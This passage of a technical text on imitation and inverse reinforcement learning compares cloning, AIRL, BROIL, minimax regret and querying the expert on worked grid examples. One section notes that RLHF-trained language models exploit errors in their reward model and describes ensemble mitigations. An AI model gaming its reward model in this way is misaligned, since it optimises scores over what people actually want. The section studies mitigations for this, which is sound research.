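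In the delivery robot example, assuming that the reward depends only on the state implies that the expert dislikes blue floor rather than the turn towards it. Both turns start from the same state, so they must earn the same reward, and only the blue floor can explain the difference in the expert's behaviour. If the expert actually disliked the turn, perhaps because it is sharp, the robot will make needless detours in the second building.

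With state-only rewards, AIRL consistently reached the goal in the altered maze. Fu and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot, the "ant", to run, then disabled and shrank its front legs. With the learned reward, the altered ant learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored 130. The copied GAIL policy scored −59 and training with the true reward gave 316, so the inferred reward was useful but fell well short of the true one.

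The restriction can also make imitation worse in the original environment. Each learner in this comparison received 50 demonstrations, and nothing changed between training and testing:

| Learner | Ant | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 1,359 | 1,643 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on actions | 1,239 | 1,840 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 1,089 | 892 |
| Expert | 1,538 | 1,811 |

When the environment stayed the same, learning a reward made little difference as long as the reward could depend on actions. On the Half-Cheetah, another simulated runner, making the reward depend only on states roughly halved the score. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies which environments and training algorithms make it possible to learn a transferable reward, and proposes combining two algorithms, PPO and SAC.

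### A test that would separate the two views

Cloning is hard to beat if the learner stays in the expert's environment and the expert's policy belongs to a small set of policies. Reasoning about rewards can help if the rewards have a much shorter description than the policies. It can also help in a new environment, but the designers must then know enough about the reward to rule out rewards for merely repeating the expert's actions.

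In many comparisons between the two approaches, including SQIL's car race, the learners also differ in whether they can practise. The maze test controls for this better, because the agents with state-only rewards and those with unrestricted rewards both retrained in the new maze. Practice alone therefore cannot explain why only the state-only agents succeeded.

A more complete experiment would start from one set of demonstrations and compare four agents: a clone, an agent that plans with the clone's log-probabilities as its reward, an agent that plans with an inferred reward from a restricted class, and an agent that plans with the true reward. The three planning agents would get the same amount of practice. The log-probability reward contains no information about the expert beyond what the clone has, so if the agent using it beat the clone, the advantage would come from planning. If the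 agent with the inferred reward did better still, the further gain would come from that reward and the assumptions behind it.

The researchers could then separately vary the number of demonstrations, the number of equally good actions and the transition probabilities. They should also include tasks where the restriction is false, such as one where the person dislikes sharp turns regardless of the floor. If the inferred reward helps only when the restriction is true, its advantage depends on what the designers already knew about the task.

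## What caution costs, and how the rules compare on one problem

An agent that averages over rewards may run into a rare disaster, and one that plans for the worst reward may give up nearly everything else to avoid it. How much it should give up depends on the application. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, compare a self-driving car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unknown pattern on the floor. Neither has a demonstration of what to do. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the robot can clean the pattern with little risk. Even a car can be too cautious, for instance if it never merges onto a busy highway.

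### Mixing the average with the worst cases

Their method, BROIL, lets designers set the amount of caution with a number L between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the largest value of

L · (average return) + (1 − L) · (CVaR of the return)

The average is over the whole reward posterior, while the CVaR covers only the fraction f of rewards that are worst for the policy, such as the worst 5%. The agent plans for the mean reward when L = 1, and considers only the worst fraction, still weighted by probability, when L = 0. If f is 5%, a disastrous reward with a probability of 0.01% gets only 0.2% of the weight in the CVaR, whereas in worst-case planning it could determine the policy by itself. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that guarantees based on the single worst reward are often loose, because that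 reward may be very improbable given the demonstrations.

ActiveVaR uses value at risk to decide when to ask for help. Value at risk ignores how bad the rarest cases are, and finding the policy that maximises it is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm is known. CVaR avoids both problems, because one can write it as

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − E[max(0, σ − return)] / f]

To see why this works, start with σ below every possible return, so that the second term is zero. Raising σ by a small amount increases the first term by the same amount and the second by that amount times P(return < σ)/f. Raising σ therefore increases the whole expression until a fraction f of the rewards give a return below σ. At that point, the expression equals the average return over those rewards.

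With sampled rewards r₁, r₂, … that have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the whole problem becomes a linear program. It searches for an occupancy d, a number σ and one number zᵢ for each reward:

maximise L · Σ pᵢ · (d · rᵢ) + (1 − L) · (σ − Σ pᵢ · zᵢ / f),
subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − d · rᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every reward i

Here d · rᵢ is the return under reward i, and d must satisfy the usual balance condition. Since a larger zᵢ lowers the score, the best solution sets each zᵢ to its smallest allowed value, max(0, σ − d · rᵢ). On a grid of 3,600 states, a laptop solved the program in about two minutes, not counting the time to sample the posterior.

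### Measuring against the expert

A second version of BROIL replaces the return with the learner's return minus the expert's under the same reward. The two versions can disagree. Suppose two rewards are equally probable. Under the first, a white tile costs 3 and a red one 4. Under the second, a white tile costs 1 and a red one 5. The expert crossed four white tiles where the only alternative was four red ones. The learner starts elsewhere and has two routes:

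| Learner's route | Return, first reward | Return, second reward | Minus expert's, first | Minus expert's, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One white, one red | −7 | −6 | +5 | −2 |
| Four white | −12 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

With L = 0 and a small f, the first version compares −7 with −12, so it crosses the red tile. The second compares −2 with 0, so it stays on white.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, explain the difference through features. If the learner and the expert collect a feature equally often, it cancels out, no matter how uncertain its weight is. Only departures from the expert's behaviour carry risk, so this version makes unfamiliar places look more dangerous. The learner can still improve on an imperfect expert, because if the posterior shows clearly that something is bad, doing it less often than the expert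 raises the score under nearly every reward.

### Two small tests of BROIL

The first test uses only a prior, with no demonstrations. A factory machine ages through four states, and in each state the operator can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average but can be very expensive, especially when the machine is old. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the prior and set f to 1%.

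The best policy never replaces parts when L = 1, but when L = 0 it always replaces them in the fourth state and sometimes, at random, in the second and third. The randomness is a hedge, since the cost of parts is also uncertain. Intermediate values of L greatly improved the worst cases while slightly lowering the average return. But the worst 1% of 2,000 rewards is only 20 rewards, so the most cautious policies depend on a few extreme samples.

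In the second test, the learner saw one demonstration in a small grid with white and red cells. The expert kept to white cells on the way to the exit. The demonstration did not show what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest way out went through red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and set f to 5%.

The policy for the mean reward took the shortcut through red. The first version of BROIL at L = 0 also took the shortcut, because white cells might have low rewards too and the long way round has many of them, but it crossed only one red cell. The version measured against the expert avoided red completely at L = 0 and moved toward the shortcut as L increased. A designer who wants the robot to keep off unfamiliar floor therefore has to measure the policy against the expert as well as set a low L.

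LPAL, the linear program for the apprenticeship game, also avoided red. Brown and colleagues allowed weights of either sign, so LPAL had to match the expert's feature counts as closely as possible. From a different starting point, this led to a very random policy that sometimes took a long time to reach the exit. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning also behaved randomly and sometimes crossed red cells. Both versions of BROIL did much better than these two methods on performance across the posterior, which BROIL optimises. The test had no true reward, so it cannot show whether avoiding red was right.

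### BROIL without known transition probabilities

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed and colleagues' version, PG-BROIL, needs neither, because it learns by practice with a policy gradient, a method that repeatedly adjusts a policy to make successful actions more likely:

1. Run the current policy several times.
2. Score the same runs under every sampled reward, and average the scores to estimate the policy's return under each.
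3. Find σ by trying each of these returns in the CVaR formula.
4. Adjust the policy to improve its return under all the rewards, giving extra weight to those with returns at or below σ. Go back to step 1.

A reward under which the policy's return is above σ gets a weight of L times its probability. Each of the other rewards gets a weight of L + (1 − L)/f times its probability. With L = 0.5 and f = 5%, these factors are 0.5 and 10.5, so the rewards under which the policy does badly count 21 times as much relative to their probabilities. Using more rewards takes more computation but no more practice.

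In one test, a simulated robot could go through a grey area that was worth +5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. The robot drove straight through when L was high and went around when L was low. But at L = 0 training became unstable, and the resulting policy was worse than the one for L = 0.2 both on average and in the worst cases.

Javed and colleagues then learned reward posteriors from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In one task, a robot should pick up trash on a white floor and keep out of a grey border. In another, a robot arm should reach a target, and a region that no demonstration had entered sometimes lay in the way. The mean-reward learner used the same posterior as PG-BROIL:

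| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey border | Arm: steps in unknown region | Arm: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Caution did not hurt performance here, and the robot collected more trash. In the preferred demonstrations, the robot spent most of its time on white floor, so the mean reward gave being on white floor about as much weight as collecting trash. A robot could do well under that reward by driving around on white floor. But many of the sampled rewards gave white floor a negative weight, so a policy that also had to do well under those could not rely on it. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and none of the five other methods scored above 1.7.

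These gains depend on L, which Javed and colleagues set to 0.8 for the trash task, 0.15 for the arm and 0.3 for Boxing. For the trash task and Boxing, they report the best value. Designers who don't know the true reward can't choose L by its results. In a second set of runs on the trash task, PG-BROIL collected slightly more trash but spent 2.0 steps in the grey border instead of 0.1.

Caution also requires an accurate estimate of the worst rewards. Without one, it can lower the average return while giving little protection, as seems to have happened in Bajgar and colleagues' grid tests of QVIRL.

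### The same choice in language models

Developers of language models face this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. The language model can exploit errors in the reward model.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models and combining their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The average alone is not cautious, because one model that overrates a response still raises it. The lowest score is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) mixes the score of one main reward model with a worst-case score, using a weight like BROIL's L.

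Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three options from one formula. They imagine an opponent who may change the probabilities of the rewards but pays τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original ones. Under the opponent's best choice, an uncertain reward r is worth

−τ · log E[exp(−r/τ)]

If τ is very large, the opponent can change almost nothing, so the result is close to the average. If τ is close to zero, the result is close to the lowest possible reward. If r is normally distributed, the result is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2τ.

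The formula also shows the assumptions behind each option. Taking the lowest score, for example, ignores how probable that score is. Hahami and colleagues cite experiments in which this did worse than taking the average when there were too few reward models or their errors were correlated. They suggest CVaR for distributions with very heavy tails, where a few extreme values dominate the formula.

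### Every rule on one problem

A robot has to cross a floor of white and red tiles. Each white step gives a reward of −1 and each red step gives −c, and later rewards are not discounted. The designers' prior assigns probability 0.5 to c = 1, 0.45 to c = 4 and 0.05 to c = 16.

An optimal expert demonstrates four white steps, at a total cost of 4, although one white and one red step would have led to the same place. This shortcut would have cost 2 if c = 1, 5 if c = 4, and 17 if c = 16. The expert would have taken it if c = 1, so the demonstration rules out that value, and the probabilities of the other two scale up to 0.9 and 0.1.

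The robot starts in a place that the demonstration doesn't cover. It can rejoin the expert's path at the same point by two routes, a short one with two white steps and one red, and a detour with eight white steps:

| Robot's policy | Cost if c = 4 (90%) | Cost if c = 16 (10%) | Average cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 | 18 | 7.2 | 10 |
| Detour | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Short route on one run in six | 7.7 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 |

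**Most probable reward.** A robot that plans with c = 4 expects a total penalty of 6 for the short route and 8 for the detour, so it crosses the red tile.

The **mean reward** rule uses the mean of c, which is 5.2. The short route then costs 7.2 on average, so the robot still crosses, but the short route's advantage is much smaller.

Under **worst-case planning**, the robot takes the detour because it never costs more than 8, while the short route may cost 18. The detour costs 0.8 more on average, but it avoids the short route's 10% chance of costing 18.

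**Minimax regret** makes the largest possible expected regret as small as it can be. If the robot crosses with probability p, its expected regret is 2(1 − p) when c = 4 and 10p when c = 16. The larger of these is smallest at p = 1/6, where they are equal. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) explains more generally that when neither option is better in every possible case, choosing between them at random balances the possible losses. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same criterion to any finite set of possible tasks, including tasks with different transition probabilities.

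**BROIL.** With f = 10%, the worst cases for the short route are exactly those with c = 16. The robot crosses if 7.2L + 18(1 − L) < 8, which requires L to be above about 0.93. The threshold falls to 0.83 with f = 20% and to 0.33 with f = 50%, so f matters as much as L. Measuring against the expert doesn't change these thresholds, because the expert's four white steps cost 4 under both remaining rewards.

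**Reward 1 on the demonstration, 0 elsewhere.** With γ = 0.9, the three unrewarded steps of the crossing multiply the value of rejoining the expert's path by 0.73, and the eight of the detour multiply it by 0.43. The robot therefore crosses. It would also cross with c = 1,000, since only the number of unrewarded steps affects its choice. If the designers instead define familiar steps by tile colour, all eight white steps of the detour earn 1 and the robot takes the detour.

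**Cloning.** The demonstration contains no action for the robot's starting place, so cloning doesn't determine the route.

**Asking.** If one model of the expert predicts the short route and another the detour, Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks the expert. From the answer, the robot learns which value of c is right. It then loses 6 in 90% of cases and 8 in the rest, or 6.2 on average. For a robot that would otherwise cross, an answer reduces the average loss by 1, which is as much as it loses on one white step. Bajgar and colleagues note that a learner need not investigate rewards further once it knows which action is better. Here the robot only needs to know whether c is above or below 6.

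The formula from Hahami and colleagues leads to the short route if τ is above about 10.8. Its approximation with the variance does so above 8.1, so between these values the approximation understates the danger enough to change the route. It treats the uncertainty as symmetric, but here the surprises are mostly bad. If τ is below 0.6, the approximation overstates the danger and gives the short route a cost above 18, which is more than the route could ever cost.

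### What can reverse the choice

Suppose the prior gave c = 16 a probability of 0.10 and c = 4 a probability of 0.40. The posterior probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.8, and the mean of c would be 6.4. The short route's average total penalty would be 8.4, so a robot that plans with the mean reward would take the detour. The demonstration is the same and fits both values equally well, so the route depends on the designers' initial guess. The robot switches to the detour when the posterior probability of c = 16 passes 1/6. Further demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because the expert would avoid red in all of them.

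The most probable reward would still favour crossing, since c = 4 remains more likely than c = 16. Worst-case planning and minimax regret would also give the same answers as before, because they use only the list of possible values, but they still depend on the designers' judgement about that list. Without c = 16, every planning rule would lead to the short route, and with c = 100 on the list, minimax regret would lead to crossing on only about 2% of runs.

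The scale of the rewards can matter even more. As Brown and Niekum point out, one must fix it before comparing regrets. The example does this by setting the cost of a white step to 1. In their grid test, Brown and colleagues instead scaled the weights so that their squares sum to 1. Applied to this example, that gives the following costs:

| | White step | Red step | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
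| c = 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 1.94 |
| c = 16 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.50 |

The detour now has the largest possible cost. Worst-case planning and BROIL's first version both lead to the short route, even at L = 0, although the probabilities and the ratio of red to white have not changed. If a white step takes a known amount of time or energy, the designers have a good reason to fix the cost of white and let the cost of red vary.

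Caution does the most harm when trying something would reveal whether it is good. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two slot machines. The agent's recordings cover only one of them, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent plays that machine forever. If it instead averages over the possibilities and plans to learn from what it sees, it tries the other machine briefly, then keeps playing whichever seems better. It loses a little if the new machine is worse and gains much more if it is better. On 33 benchmark datasets, an algorithm built on this idea roughly matched the leading cautious methods, and among realistic tasks it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor.

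The agent in that example sees its payouts. A robot that learns only from demonstrations gets no such feedback, so it learns nothing about c by crossing the red tile. Suppose the robot had to make the trip twice, and someone told it the cost after its first crossing. Even under the second prior, it would then be better to cross on the first trip. The first trip would cost 8.4 on average and the second 6.4, for a total of 14.8, against 16 for two detours.

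### What each rule needs

The rules also differ in what the designers must supply. Most of those that plan need either known transition probabilities or a chance to practise:

| Rule | Transition probabilities or practice | Prior | Expert after the recordings | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Neither | None | Not needed, except in DAgger | States the expert never visited; policies the learner cannot represent |
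| Most probable reward | One of the two | Over rewards | Not needed | A less probable reward is true and calls for different behaviour |
| Mean reward | One of the two | Over rewards, on a common scale | Not needed | Rare disasters are unacceptable, or the agent could still learn about the reward |
| Worst-case planning | One of the two | Only a set of possible rewards | Not needed | The set includes very unlikely bad rewards, so the agent avoids everything unfamiliar |
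| Minimax regret | Usually known transition probabilities | Only a set of possible rewards | Not needed | Large problems, which are hard to compute; very wide sets, where it may toss a coin |
| BROIL | Known transition probabilities; practice for PG-BROIL | Over rewards, plus L and f | Not needed | The posterior misjudges the worst rewards, or L doesn't suit the task |
| Low fallback reward | Practice or additional recordings | One fixed number for all uncovered steps | Not needed | The quickest way back is dangerous, or ending the run pays better than returning |
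| Asking | Neither for Cohen and colleagues' imitator; known transition probabilities for ActiveVaR | Over policies or rewards | Needed | The expert is unavailable or too slow, or the true policy or reward is missing from the prior |
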